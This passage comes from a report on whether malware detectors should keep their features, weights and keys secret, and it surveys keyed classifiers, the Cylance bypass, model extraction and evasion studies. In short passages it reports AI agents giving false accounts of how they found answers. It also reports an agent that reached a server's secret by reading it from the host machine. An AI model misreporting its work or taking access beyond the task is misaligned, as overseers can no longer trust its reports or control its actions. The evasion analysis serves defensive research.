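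MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, looked for a more efficient way to make many keyed classifiers, so that every device could have its own. They adapted a pre-trained model to each key, either by adjusting all of its weights or by adding a small number of new weights and training only those. They tested each method against an attacker who ignored the key and one who trained a substitute model with a guessed key. The table gives their results for the largest blocks of pixels.

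| | All weights adjusted | Few weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate computing time per key | 60 GPU-hours | 20 GPU-hours |
| Accuracy without an attack | 82.02% | 79.71% |
| Accuracy when the attacker ignored the key | 78.69% | 78.96% |
| Accuracy when the attacker guessed a key | 79.58% | 0.73% |

Training only a few weights looked just as good as the alternative until the attacker took the key into account. Such an attacker could defeat the classifier even with a wrong guess at the key, whereas a wrong guess at an AES key is worthless. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the few weights they trained did not fully capture the key's effect. Tests against only attackers who ignored the key would have suggested that the classifier could be rekeyed safely with little training.

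### Different keys for different customers

Some proposals assume that an attacker will defeat one copy of a classifier and aim to stop the same attack from working on the others. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) train an image classifier so that its internal values stay within certain limits on ordinary images. Once in use, the classifier raises an alarm if a value goes outside these limits. The design is public, but the choice of limits is secret and serves as the key.

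They tested three networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and kept false alarms below 1%. On one network, the alarm caught 94% of the altered images that fooled the classifier in one attack, but at most 5% in the attack they considered strongest. They said they were trying to stop large-scale attacks that take little effort, and that attacks that take more effort could break the defence.

The strength of the defence also depended on the key. When Shumailov and colleagues tried three kinds of limit on the same network, the detection rates for one attack were 94%, 92% and 61%. AES users can pick a key at random without worrying that it will be weak, but a vendor using this method would have to test each key before using it. Shumailov and colleagues also expected attackers who knew the full design to work out the limits by trying different inputs, and they proposed changing the key in response.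 That meets the first of Carlini and colleagues' conditions but not the second.

*Sitatapatra*, from several of the same researchers, extends the idea by using the key both to limit the network's internal values and to change how strongly the network responds to different parts of its own calculations. Shumailov and colleagues concede that an attacker who gets hold of one device and studies its answers can still fool that device. The scheme is meant to protect devices with different keys. In tests on the same two image collections, this protection worked better when the keys were very different, and attacks sometimes carried over between similar keys.

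They suggest that a camera maker could use a separate key for each bank it supplies and divide its mass-market cameras into several dozen families, since a separate key for every cheap camera would be impractical. An antivirus vendor could do something similar, so that an attacker who bought the home edition would learn less about the version a bank used. Home users in the same family would still share the same weaknesses. Extra false alarms would also be a problem, because a false-positive rate of 1% is ten times the most that vendors usually accept.

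Keys might also help a vendor trace an attack that they failed to stop. If the vendor could reliably identify which model the attacker had used to prepare the attack, it would know which group of customers the attacker belonged to. With one simple attack and two very different keys, a second classifier could usually identify the model used to prepare an image. With three attacks mixed together, it identified fewer than 30% of the images made with either of those keys.

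### Recent keyed and randomised designs

Researchers were still proposing keyed classifiers in 2026, though they made modest claims for the keys. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a system for detecting altered inputs whose only secret is a fixed string of bits. It assumes an attacker who knows the rest of the design and assigns a probability to each possible string, much as Shannon's enemy knew the probability of each key. Because the string is fixed, its secrecy depends on how much the attacker can learn about it from the system's answers.

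Two other designs use keys for different purposes. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) rearranges the inside of a network to hinder tampering with its weights. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible arrangements, but the paper does not claim cryptographic secrecy and says that channel statistics may reveal roughly how the channels are grouped. *SpanKey* (2026) controls who can use a network. It also offers no cryptographic guarantee, and it assumes a limit on queries because an attacker with unlimited queries might be able to estimate the secret.

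A detector that uses fresh randomness has no secret key to leak. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that randomly leaves out some of a file's features, adds noise to others, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the majority verdict. They can prove that the verdict will stay the same if an attacker changes the features by no more than a certain amount. That limit matters because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, altered malware has to keep working but need not closely resemble the original.

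Randomness can also make a detector less accurate. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) says that an earlier use of this voting method on Windows malware significantly reduced accuracy. Sethi and colleagues mention a cruder approach, a classifier that deliberately gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. A malware detector that did this would flag about 20% of harmless files, 200 times as many as a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

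A vendor could instead use a moving-target defence, switching between several models or regularly replacing some of them so that attackers do not know which one they face. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several such defences on Android and Windows malware and found that attackers could still evade them at high rates.

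### Changing a key and retraining a model

Generating a new AES key takes almost no computing. Getting it safely to everyone who needs it is harder, and Kerckhoffs warned armies not to count on doing that throughout a long campaign. A keyed detector needs further work after the new key is generated. Mrdovic and Perunicic's system had to learn a new list of words for each set of separators, and the list didn't stop growing much until the system had processed 96 hours of traffic. A site that had stored its traffic could learn the new list from it without waiting another four days.

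For each key, an antivirus vendor would also have to set a new threshold and check for false alarms. Even a rough check would require at least a million harmless files, because a false-positive rate of 0.001% would produce only about ten false alarms among them. With several dozen groups of customers, the vendor would have several dozen models to test and support every time it retrained.

Even then, the new model might have many of the old one's weaknesses. One way to measure this is to take the altered files that got past the old model and see how many also get past the new one:

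r = files that get past both models ÷ files that got past the old model

For an authentication code with a 128-bit tag, changing the key reduces r to about 1 in 2¹²⁸, because a forged message that worked with the old key would work with the new one only by chance. *Sitatapatra* contains enough data to calculate r for image classifiers with different keys. For two of the three networks in the study, every image altered by one attack fooled the first classifier of the pair. The value of r was 1.6% for the network that read handwritten digits and 58.1% for the one that classified CIFAR-10 images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the alarm caught fewer than 2% of the altered images. That network also misclassified about 10% of unaltered images, which accounts for some of the 58.1% but not most of it.

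These figures may not apply to malware, but there is reason to expect some overlap, because two good detectors have to agree about most files, whatever their keys. If each catches 97.8% of malware, as Nguyen and colleagues' neural networks did at a false-positive rate of 1%, they can disagree about at most 4.4% of it. They could still differ more on files that an attacker had altered to fool one of them. But a vendor can't make its detectors as different as AES is under two different keys, because they all have to find the same malware.

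Retraining has one advantage over changing a cipher's key, which doesn't remove flaws in the cipher's design. A vendor that retrains its detector can include files that the old model missed, so the new model may catch similar ones even if attackers know its weights. This benefit comes from the new training data and doesn't depend on secrecy.

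## How long a detector's details stay secret

Keeping a detector's details secret protects customers only until attackers recover those details. Publishing a model that attackers would have within a week lets little extra malware through, but publishing one that would otherwise stay secret for years could do much more harm.

### The Cylance case

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could make Cylance's antivirus product accept almost any malware. Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year for $1.4 billion, relied on a learned model more heavily than its competitors did. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the researchers bought a copy of the product and reverse-engineered it, which showed them which features the model used and how it weighed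 them. Cylance's chief scientist put the number of features at 4 million, and the researchers had expected to spend weeks or months finding the most influential ones, but they came across a general weakness first.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. CERT/CC thought that attackers would need little effort at either rate, and that unskilled ones could manage it. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances.

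Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance first, but held back one detail to give the company time to respond. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible". Cylance had a patch by 21 July and sent it to customers automatically. It later told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the problem.

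CERT/CC was less sure. It expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the features left in the model would "almost certainly" give attackers enough to work with. It also thought the researchers' method of recovering features would probably work on other vendors' learned detectors. It based its doubts about the patch on attacks against other classifiers, such as face recognition systems, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. Its view was an informed guess, made without a test of the patched model.

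People who favour publication can cite the Cylance case as a failure of secrecy. Cylance had not published its model, yet two researchers with a purchased copy learned enough to defeat it, while customers had no easy way to find the weakness themselves. People who favour secrecy can point out that the researchers found the weakness by studying the model's details, and that publishing them would have saved criminals that work. Chistyakov and Andreev cited the case in support of secrecy when they advised vendors to keep models off customers' computers.

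Both readings are fair, and the case doesn't settle which is right. Cylance had a version of the product by 2015, so its secrets may have lasted about four years, or criminals may have recovered them earlier and kept quiet. Nor does anyone know how soon honest researchers would have found the weakness if the model had been published. The case does show that the detector was too weak to rely on once someone understood it. A vendor whose product misses half of the malware altered in some simple way has a serious problem whether or not it publishes anything.

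### The files that Elastic had not tried to hide

In 2021, a few days after Elastic made its endpoint protection available to all users, a researcher decoded some of the files that the product placed on each computer and posted the findings on Twitter. Elastic had compressed the files and encoded them with a simple key.

Elastic replied that it had never meant the files to be secret, and that nobody can stop a sufficiently dedicated person from reading what a security product installs. It said it had thought when designing the system that someone was likely to do so. Elastic had an obvious reason to say this after its files were decoded, but the weak encoding and its decision the following year to publish the rules itself both fit its account.

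The researcher had criticised specific choices, including the exceptions Elastic used to prevent false alarms. Elastic defended these choices by pointing to its other layers of protection. The points it answered concerned rules and decoy files for catching ransomware, not the weights of its malware model. The episode is therefore good evidence that outsiders can read a product's rules soon after release, but weaker evidence about how soon they can use a learned model.

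### Why a model on a customer's computer can be recovered

A detector that works offline has to carry everything it needs to reach a verdict, so its weights, its threshold and the code that extracts features must all be on the customer's computer. A vendor can encrypt the weights, but the product has to decrypt them before it can score a file, so the decryption key must be there too. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering* calls any program that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets "broken by design".

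Vendors can still slow this work with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is much harder to read. Quarkslab, a security company that develops such protections, says obfuscation multiplies the work an attacker must do but is not security.

Restricting sales does little to keep a detector's details secret. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, writes that copies of security products turn up in customer trials, on university download sites and in badly configured online storage. Some vendors refuse to sell to researchers or require a minimum number of licences, which Elze thinks mostly hinders independent researchers and small laboratories. Such a policy could reduce the number of honest people who examine the product while doing little to keep it from attackers.

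Retraining makes the recovered weights out of date, so how much secrecy a vendor gets depends on how often it replaces the model. Suppose it releases a new model every R days and an attacker needs A days to recover each one. If A is smaller than R, the current model is secret for this share of the time:

A ÷ R

Cylance said it retrained its model about every six months. If attackers took four weeks to recover a model's details, each model would be secret for about 15% of its life. If they took four days, the share would fall to about 2%, and the vendor would need a new model every eight days to keep the current one secret even half the time. It would also have to check each model for false alarms. An attacker who has analysed one version can usually reuse much of that work on the next, which would shorten the time later models stay secret. Elze adds that comparing two versions shows what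 the vendor changed and which problems it quietly fixed.

### What reverse engineering costs now

A, the time an attacker needs, has been falling. Elze and colleagues used language models to analyse five commercial endpoint products, and work that had taken skilled people weeks took days. The models mapped each product and compared its versions, while a person checked the results. The approach worked across vendors with only small adjustments. Elze says that a product's local models, their features and their thresholds can often be understood well enough to tell what the product "values and what it ignores". Elze doesn't name the products or give exact times, so outsiders can't check how much time was saved or how much of that saving concerned learned models.

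Other kinds of software show the same trend. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports on decomp.dev, a website where volunteers rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Several people used to need years to rebuild a moderately large game. In October 2026 the site's administrator announced that it would close, because models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work so much easier that the community had fallen apart. The next month Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, described how the security company Intezer had used AI, the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware.

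These projects recovered program logic, which in a detector would be the feature extraction code, the rules and the comparison with the threshold. A model's weights, by contrast, are a long list of numbers, and an attacker who has found the list and understood its format can run the model without rebuilding any source code. The weights may therefore be easier to copy than a game, though much harder to interpret. None of the projects Koebler and Zorz describe involved a malware detector, and a vendor that expects to be attacked can obfuscate its product more heavily than most software companies do.

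Heavy obfuscation still worked against one capable model in the spring of 2026. In Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, researchers hid a password check in a small program and made 21 protected versions of it with a tool called Tigress. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password from each version, and from an unprotected one, without running the program. Two tests failed for technical reasons, and the model solved eight of the other 20.

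| Protection | Tests completed | Solved | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Several layers | 7 | 0 | – |

The researchers applied the strongest settings to six of the protected programs the model had solved, and it solved them again at up to 4.5 times the cost. They then spent the rest of a one-week project using the same model to write new forms of obfuscation, and the model failed against the best of these. AI can therefore help vendors hide their programs as well as help attackers read them.

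The test limited the model's budget and didn't let it run the program, which someone who has bought an antivirus product can do. Elastic Security Labs expected protections that exploit the second restriction to weaken as AI agents get better tools. Quarkslab gave its agents those tools, in experiments that ended with a newer model, Opus 5. The agents had to recover hidden text from protected programs, and at one stage they took about 45 minutes on average. They ran the parts of each program that produced the text, without ever undoing the obfuscation. Since a detector also has to use its own weights whenever it scans a file, obfuscation that only makes the code hard to read may give it little protection.

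AI analysis can also be wrong. Some of Quarkslab's agents gave the right answer but a false account of how they had found it, and others decided that a harmless program was spying on its users. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), which studied people using older AI models, found that experts often followed the AI's false leads about security flaws and sometimes spent longer on the code than they would have without help. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three AI agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles and list four weaknesses, one of which is that the agents trust what they observe too much. These errors would waste an attacker's time, but an attacker can easily check a copied detector by comparing its verdicts with the product's.

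Defenders gain from the same tools. Bukhteyev (2025), in *Generative AI for Reverse Engineering*, says that AI cut the time needed to analyze XLoader, a heavily protected malware family, from days to hours. A vendor can also look for weaknesses in its own product, with the advantage of having the source code. Elze argues that attackers will still be faster, because they can use a finding within days, while a vendor needs weeks or months to test a fix and send it to every customer. Cylance produced its first fix in three days, although according to CERT/CC it may have been incomplete.

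It is unclear how many criminals recover learned models. The known cases come from researchers, who publish their work. The skill required used to be a good reason to think that few criminals did this, but that reason is becoming weaker.

### What moving the model to a server protects

A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers gives customers no copy to reverse-engineer. How much of the detector this hides depends on which steps still run on the customer's computer.

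| What runs on the customer's computer | What an attacker can recover from it | What stays on the server |
|---|---|---|
| The whole detector | Feature set, weights and threshold | Nothing |
| Feature extraction only | Feature set | Weights and threshold |
| Software that uploads the whole file | None of these | Feature set, weights and threshold |

Kaspersky's Android product belongs in the second row, because the phone collects an app's features and sends them to a model in the cloud. This protects the weights but probably not the feature list. Uploading whole files would protect both, but it would use more data, take longer and give customers less privacy.

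Servers are also easier to update. On 21 July 2019 BlackBerry announced that it had already corrected Cylance's cloud scoring and that new software for customers' computers would follow over the next few days.

An attacker can still learn from a server's answers. Model extraction means recovering a model, or a close copy, from either the shipped product or its answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that an attacker using the answers sends many queries, records the outputs and trains a new model to imitate them. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes attackers who want a good classifier without paying to develop one from those who want a copy on which to prepare further attacks.

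Limits on queries work well against anyone who wants the exact weights. A verdict of "malicious" or "benign" reveals at most one bit of information. If a network has a million weights and stores each as an independent 32-bit number, identifying all of them would take at least

1,000,000 × 32 = 32 million verdicts

At 1,000 files a day, that is about 88 years. If the server returned a score between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, each answer could reveal up to about ten bits (log₂ 1001), which would cut the minimum to less than nine years. A vendor can therefore make exact copying much slower by returning only verdicts.

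But most attackers would be content with an approximate copy, which takes far fewer queries than an exact one. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) used queries to copy both research classifiers and antivirus products, and found that the copies were less useful to an attacker than the real models. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied 11 antivirus products using only their verdicts. The copies agreed with the originals 97.43% of the time, and agreement was only 1.59% lower after seven months.

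Some of that agreement is expected, because any two good detectors agree about most files. The products also mixed signatures, rules and other methods, so the result is weak evidence about how well learned weights stay secret. The small decline over seven months is more worrying for vendors, because it suggests that updating a product doesn't quickly make an old copy useless.

A vendor that monitors queries has some chance of noticing an extraction attempt in progress. *HODA* proposes examining each user's queries for signs of extraction. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts to avoid detection. A large business may also legitimately submit thousands of unusual files a day, so a vendor that blocked every suspicious pattern would cut off some honest customers. The vendor cannot monitor queries at all on a computer that the attacker owns and has disconnected from the internet.

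The secrecy of a model in the cloud also depends on the security of its server. In another Quarkslab experiment, an AI agent had to get a server to accept an Android app's request. It failed repeatedly because it needed a valid authentication tag, and only the server had the information required to calculate one. Then it noticed that the researchers were running the server on the same computer and read what it needed directly from there.

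## How much knowing the features or weights helps an attacker

The value of keeping a detector's details secret depends on how much worse attackers do without them. Researchers can measure this by varying what a simulated attacker knows while keeping the detector the same. Few have done so with malware detectors, and several of the main studies are at least eight years old, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to the evasion rates a vendor should expect now.

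Some studies change the attack method along with the attacker's knowledge, so a difference in success could come from either. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the attacker who has the weights alters lists of features, while the attacker without them alters working programs. The attacker without the weights still knows what type of features the detector uses and can see its scores.

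### From no knowledge to the full model

Demontis and colleagues tested Drebin, the linear Android detector, against attackers with four levels of knowledge, from none to the whole model. Their dataset contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, they trained the detector on 30,000 apps, gave the attacker a different 30,000 to learn from, and used the rest for testing. They set the detection threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%. They also tested a hardened version of Drebin, which spreads its weights more evenly so that no single feature affects the score much.

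| What the attacker knew | Standard model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and left the malware unaltered | Close to 96% detected | Close to 96% detected |
| Nothing, but ran the malware through a commercial obfuscation tool | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| The features | No exact rate given | No exact rate given |
| The features and the learning method | No exact rate given | No exact rate given |
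| Everything, including the weights | 60% after two changes | 60% after fifteen changes |

The obfuscation test used about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections, so its rates are not strictly comparable with the rest.

An attacker who knew everything could do a lot of damage to the standard model with very few changes, but needed more than seven times as many to do equal damage to the hardened model. Demontis and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to obtain the weights in practice and treated this case as an upper limit on the harm. Assuming that attackers won't obtain the weights was safer in 2017 than it is now, at least for a model that runs on customers' devices.

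Attackers who knew only the features did less well, as Demontis and colleagues expected. But when these attackers made many changes, their malicious apps ended up with almost the same features as harmless ones. No classifier that relied on those features could then have told the two apart, even if its weights were secret. Demontis and colleagues add that so many changes might stop an app from working or leave obvious traces.

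### What the weights add once the features are known

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tried to separate the effects of knowing a detector's features, training data and learning method. They attacked PDFrate, an online research service that looked for malicious PDF files. PDFrate had 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of them that voted "malicious". Its makers had described 135 of its 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov could directly change 68 of those 135.

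The researchers started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, 97 of which scored 100%. They altered the files in two ways, which the table calls A and B, and recorded the median score PDFrate gave the altered files. Method B did not work with decision trees, so they could not use it when the attacker copied PDFrate's learning method.

| What the attacker knew | Median score, method A | Median score, method B |
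|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and learning method | 37% | – |
| Features and training data | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| All three | 28% | – |

Knowing the features alone lowered the median score from 100% to 42% or 34%. Everything else the attacker learned lowered it by only another 5 to 14 percentage points. PDFrate had no fixed threshold, but blocking files that scored above 50% would have let through at least three-quarters of the altered files in every test except the one with method A and knowledge of the features alone.

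Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributed most to PDFrate's insecurity. But all their attackers had that knowledge, so the study cannot show how PDFrate would have done if the features had been secret. None of the attackers had PDFrate's actual decision trees. The best-informed one had a copy of the model trained on the same data with the same settings.

The extra knowledge did help attackers predict whether their files would get through. When an attacker knew the learning method but had different training data, their own copy of the detector gave the files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real training data, the copy gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%. An attacker who can predict the result this well doesn't need to test files on the real detector, where a failure might alert the vendor.

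Kaspersky ran a similar comparison on a much larger model. It trained a neural network like the one in its products on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. It set the threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, and at that setting the network caught about 60% of malware. When the simulated attacker knew everything about the network, it missed about 89% of the malware it had previously caught. If every malicious file had been altered in this way, the detection rate would have been

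60% × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 7%

Kaspersky then withheld the weights. The attacker still knew how the product calculated its features and could scan files to see the verdicts, but had to train substitute networks with different designs and on different files. The attacks worked about as well as those with full knowledge, and sometimes slightly better. They took more computation steps, but an attacker would run these on their own computer, where a vendor could neither see nor limit them.

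This is awkward for Chistyakov and Andreev, because Kaspersky was simulating the cloud arrangement they had recommended. They expected the company to notice an attacker who submitted one altered file after another. In the later test, the attacker worked out the alterations on substitute models and needed the product mainly to label a collection of files. Kaspersky doesn't say how many files needed labels, so it is hard to judge whether its servers would have detected the attack.

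The test probably overstates what a criminal could do. Kaspersky changed the files' feature lists, within limits meant to keep the programs working, but does not report building and running the altered programs. Its researchers also had far more labelled files than most criminals do. The best general alteration they found hid only 17% of the files that the network had caught, and a set of several hid 25% to 30%, so an attacker would have to tailor the changes to each file. The network is also only one layer of Kaspersky's product, and other layers might catch what it misses.

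*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that withholding the weights made more difference. The paper studied Magika, a neural network that Google published in full and also used in Gmail. Magika identifies the type of an attachment so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. It doesn't decide whether the file is malicious, but a malicious file may get through if it goes to the wrong scanner. Magika is a rare example of a model whose weights were public while it was helping to protect customers.

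Nasr and colleagues used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised at the time. With the published weights, they made Magika misidentify 90% of the files. They then considered a scenario in which Google had kept its weights secret and published only a model of the same design, trained from a different random starting point. Attacks prepared on that substitute worked 35% of the time with a similar amount of alteration. But when they trained more substitutes and prepared each attack to fool all of them, the success rate came close to that of an attacker with the real weights.

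The difference between 90% and 35% does not necessarily contradict Kaspersky's result, because the two studies set different limits on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues compared attackers who could make only a limited number of changes, whereas Kaspersky let its attacker continue for longer. An attacker with an imperfect substitute wastes some changes, which matters less if more are available. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more of the file.

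On this evidence, hiding the weights may give a vendor little extra protection once attackers know the features. Attackers then have to collect data, train substitute models and alter their files more heavily, which will deter some of them. Nasr and colleagues trained their substitutes on data from a collection of 20 million files, which few criminals could easily match. Fenaux and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that attacks are less effective when the substitute differs from the target. But a well-funded attacker can overcome these difficulties.

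### What Google did after the Magika study

Google's researchers then tested whether Gmail could safely run a private model alongside the public one. Retraining the model, changing its design and changing which parts of a file it reads all made attacks harder, but an attacker with enough substitute models could overcome each change.

They had more success with a secret key. Before the private model reads a file, the system scrambles the input with one round of the AES cipher, instead of the usual ten or more. An attacker who knew the method trained 512 substitute models with other keys. The attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with nearly four times as many changes as it took to fool the public model 90% of the time. Adding rounds of AES made the model much less accurate, so stronger scrambling was not practical.

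Google put this version into Gmail. The public can still read and use Magika, but Gmail no longer uses the public weights. This is fairly close to Kerckhoffs's arrangement of a public design with a private key. However, Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the private model, or with a very large number of queries, could still fool it. It therefore doesn't clearly meet Carlini and colleagues' condition that an attacker must learn nothing about the secret from the system's answers.

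People who favour publication can point out that the study led to a better defence, and Nasr and colleagues say that publishing Magika let researchers examine a real system. But the researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, so the company could have given them the weights privately. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of attacking a working model with full knowledge of it than for the value of publishing one.

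### When the attacker doesn't know all the features

If hiding the weights does little to stop an attacker, hiding the features might do more. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested this in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The features were the pixels of each image, and the researchers hid some by cropping the edges from the attacker's copies. They made 100 attempts in each test and recorded how many succeeded on the attacker's own substitute and on the real network.

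| What the attacker lacked | Success on the substitute | Success on the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features | 86% | 7% |
| The exact design of the network | 82% or 99% | 20% or 10% |
| 30% of the training data | 93% | 18% |

Hiding features reduced the attackers' success the most. The attackers would also have wrongly expected most attempts to work, based on their own tests. Against a real product, a long series of failures might have revealed them.

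The network's design and training data also mattered a good deal here, which weakens the case for publishing everything except the weights on the assumption that weights hardly matter. However, each attacker had only one substitute model, and Nasr and colleagues found that using several makes a large difference. Attacks that alter pictures of digits may also depend on small details of the model in a way that attacks that alter malware do not.

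Suciu and colleagues ran another set of tests on Drebin, with 123,453 apps, in which the attacker poisoned the training data by adding misleading apps so that the detector would later miss a particular malicious one. The attack succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge, 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. Attackers who knew the features but not the exact learning method or its settings still succeeded about a third of the time. These figures don't directly measure evasion, but they also suggest that knowing the features helps an attacker more than knowing the details of training.

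Šrndić and Laskov's attacks on PDFrate worked well even though its makers had left 67 of its 202 features (33%) undescribed. Suciu and colleagues hid almost the same share when the success rate fell to 3%. The share of features hidden is therefore a poor guide to how much protection hiding them gives. Hidden features may not help if the known ones are enough to change the verdict.

Suciu and colleagues note that commercial detectors often combine well-known features with undisclosed ones, such as a file's reputation among the vendor's customers. Such a feature may be easier to keep secret than most, because the vendor can calculate it on its own servers from data that attackers don't have. It may also be harder for attackers to change than something inside the file.

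### Hand-written rules compared with weights

Most of these studies tested a single model, although commercial products also use signatures. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a research detector with three layers. The first contained 236 signatures from public collections, including Elastic's. The second was a set of decision trees that used the original EMBER features, and the third was a neural network that judged a program's behavior in an emulator.

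They trained the detector on up to 100,212 files, set its threshold at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and attacked it with altered versions of 700 malicious files. They report how many attacks the signatures stopped for the most robust version of the detector.

| What the attacker had | Attacks stopped by the signatures |
|---|---|
| Neither the signatures nor the trees | About 75% |
| The trees | About 75% |
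| The signatures | About 25% |
| Both | About 25% |

Having a copy of the signatures helped attackers get past them, but knowing the trees' weights did not. More generally, attacks prepared on the attacker's own models were more likely to defeat the whole detector the more the attacker knew about it. Ponte and colleagues say signatures are effective only while the vendor keeps its chosen set secret.

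Elastic publishes its rules but, as far as is known, not the weights of its malware classifier. If Ponte and colleagues' result carries over to commercial products, Elastic may have published the part that is more useful to attackers. But a vendor can write a new signature much faster than it can retrain a model, so attackers' knowledge of the rules may go out of date sooner. Ponte and colleagues did not test how well the detector would perform if its owner kept adding signatures.

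It also can't show how much keeping the features secret would help. The attacker who supposedly knew nothing used a public model trained on EMBER features, which the detector's trees also used. A real attacker might guess that a detector uses these features, since they are common in research, but a vendor with unusual features would probably be better protected than these results suggest.

### What real attackers use

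All these attackers were researchers. A common objection is that criminals rarely study a model's features or weights because they have easier ways to avoid detection. If so, most criminals would have little use for weights that a vendor published.

Nasr and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that real attackers do not calculate gradients, and say there are very few known cases of someone using gradients to harm a working system. The usual explanation is that attackers mostly have easier ways to get what they want. Nasr and colleagues add that writing malware and fooling classifiers take different skills. Ponte and colleagues say that real attackers widely use packing and obfuscation, which disguise a program's contents and need no knowledge of the detector. Joyce and colleagues' collection of initially undetected malware suggests the same.

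Low-effort methods don't always work, though. In Demontis and colleagues' test, Drebin still detected at least 90% of malware disguised with a commercial obfuscation tool, while an attacker with the weights needed only two changes to bring detection down to 60%. The tool was meant to protect legitimate apps and left parts of each program readable. Demontis and colleagues accept that more thorough encryption could defeat Drebin completely. Nasr and colleagues also present Magika as a case where attacking the model would have been easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner.

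The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Even when a vendor discovers that it missed a malicious file, it may not be able to tell whether the file's author had studied its model. And if criminals have rarely used the weights of commercial detectors, one reason may be that vendors have rarely published them. But public research models have been available as substitutes since 2018, and they don't seem to have led to many known attacks of this kind.

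There is better evidence that real attackers use published rules, since Elastic has acknowledged that attackers often exploit the rules it publishes. Anyone who can read code can understand a rule, but using a list of weights requires some knowledge of machine learning. The objection is therefore a more convincing defence of publishing weights than of publishing rules.

The difference may not last. The Cylance case showed that skilled people who study a model can find a weakness simple enough for unskilled people to exploit. Most attackers would then use that weakness without looking at the weights, so a count of attackers who calculate gradients would leave them out.

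How much any of this matters to customers depends on how many attackers would use the information. Suppose that a detector catches 60% of ordinary malware and 7% of malware whose authors know everything about it, as in Kaspersky's test. If 1% of malware came from such authors, the overall detection rate would be

0.99 × 60% + 0.01 × 7% ≈ 59.5%

If 10% did, it would be about 54.7%. Publishing the weights would cause only part of this fall, because Kaspersky's attacker did about as well without them. But these averages treat every malicious file as equally harmful. Attackers willing to study a particular detector may be more likely to target a bank or a government agency than a home user, so a small fall in the overall rate could still cause serious losses for a few customers.

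## Whether a detector can stay effective when it is fully known

If a detector caught as much malware after its weights leaked as before, its vendor could publish it without helping attackers. The network that Kaspersky tested fell far short of this standard. Some designs come much closer, but only for certain kinds of changes to malware, and they usually miss more of the malware that hasn't been altered to evade detection.

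### What Cohen proved

In *Computer Viruses* (1984), the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can always tell viruses from other programs. Suppose a detector were always right. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. Labeling this program a virus would be a false alarm, because the program would never spread, and labeling it harmless would miss a virus, because the program would then spread.

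The theorem applies to secret detectors as well as public ones. It also doesn't determine how many mistakes a detector must make. A vendor could avoid missing any virus by blocking every program, or avoid false alarms by blocking none, but useful products block some programs and allow others.

Cohen's proof does not rule out a weaker guarantee that if a detector flags a file, it will also flag every version of that file an attacker can make using a stated set of changes. A vendor can prove this by examining how its detector calculates scores, without working out what every program does. Knowing the weights would not help an attacker who could make only those changes, so F would equal S.

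### How a monotonic classifier works

A monotonic classifier gives this kind of guarantee for added content. Its score f satisfies the rule

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

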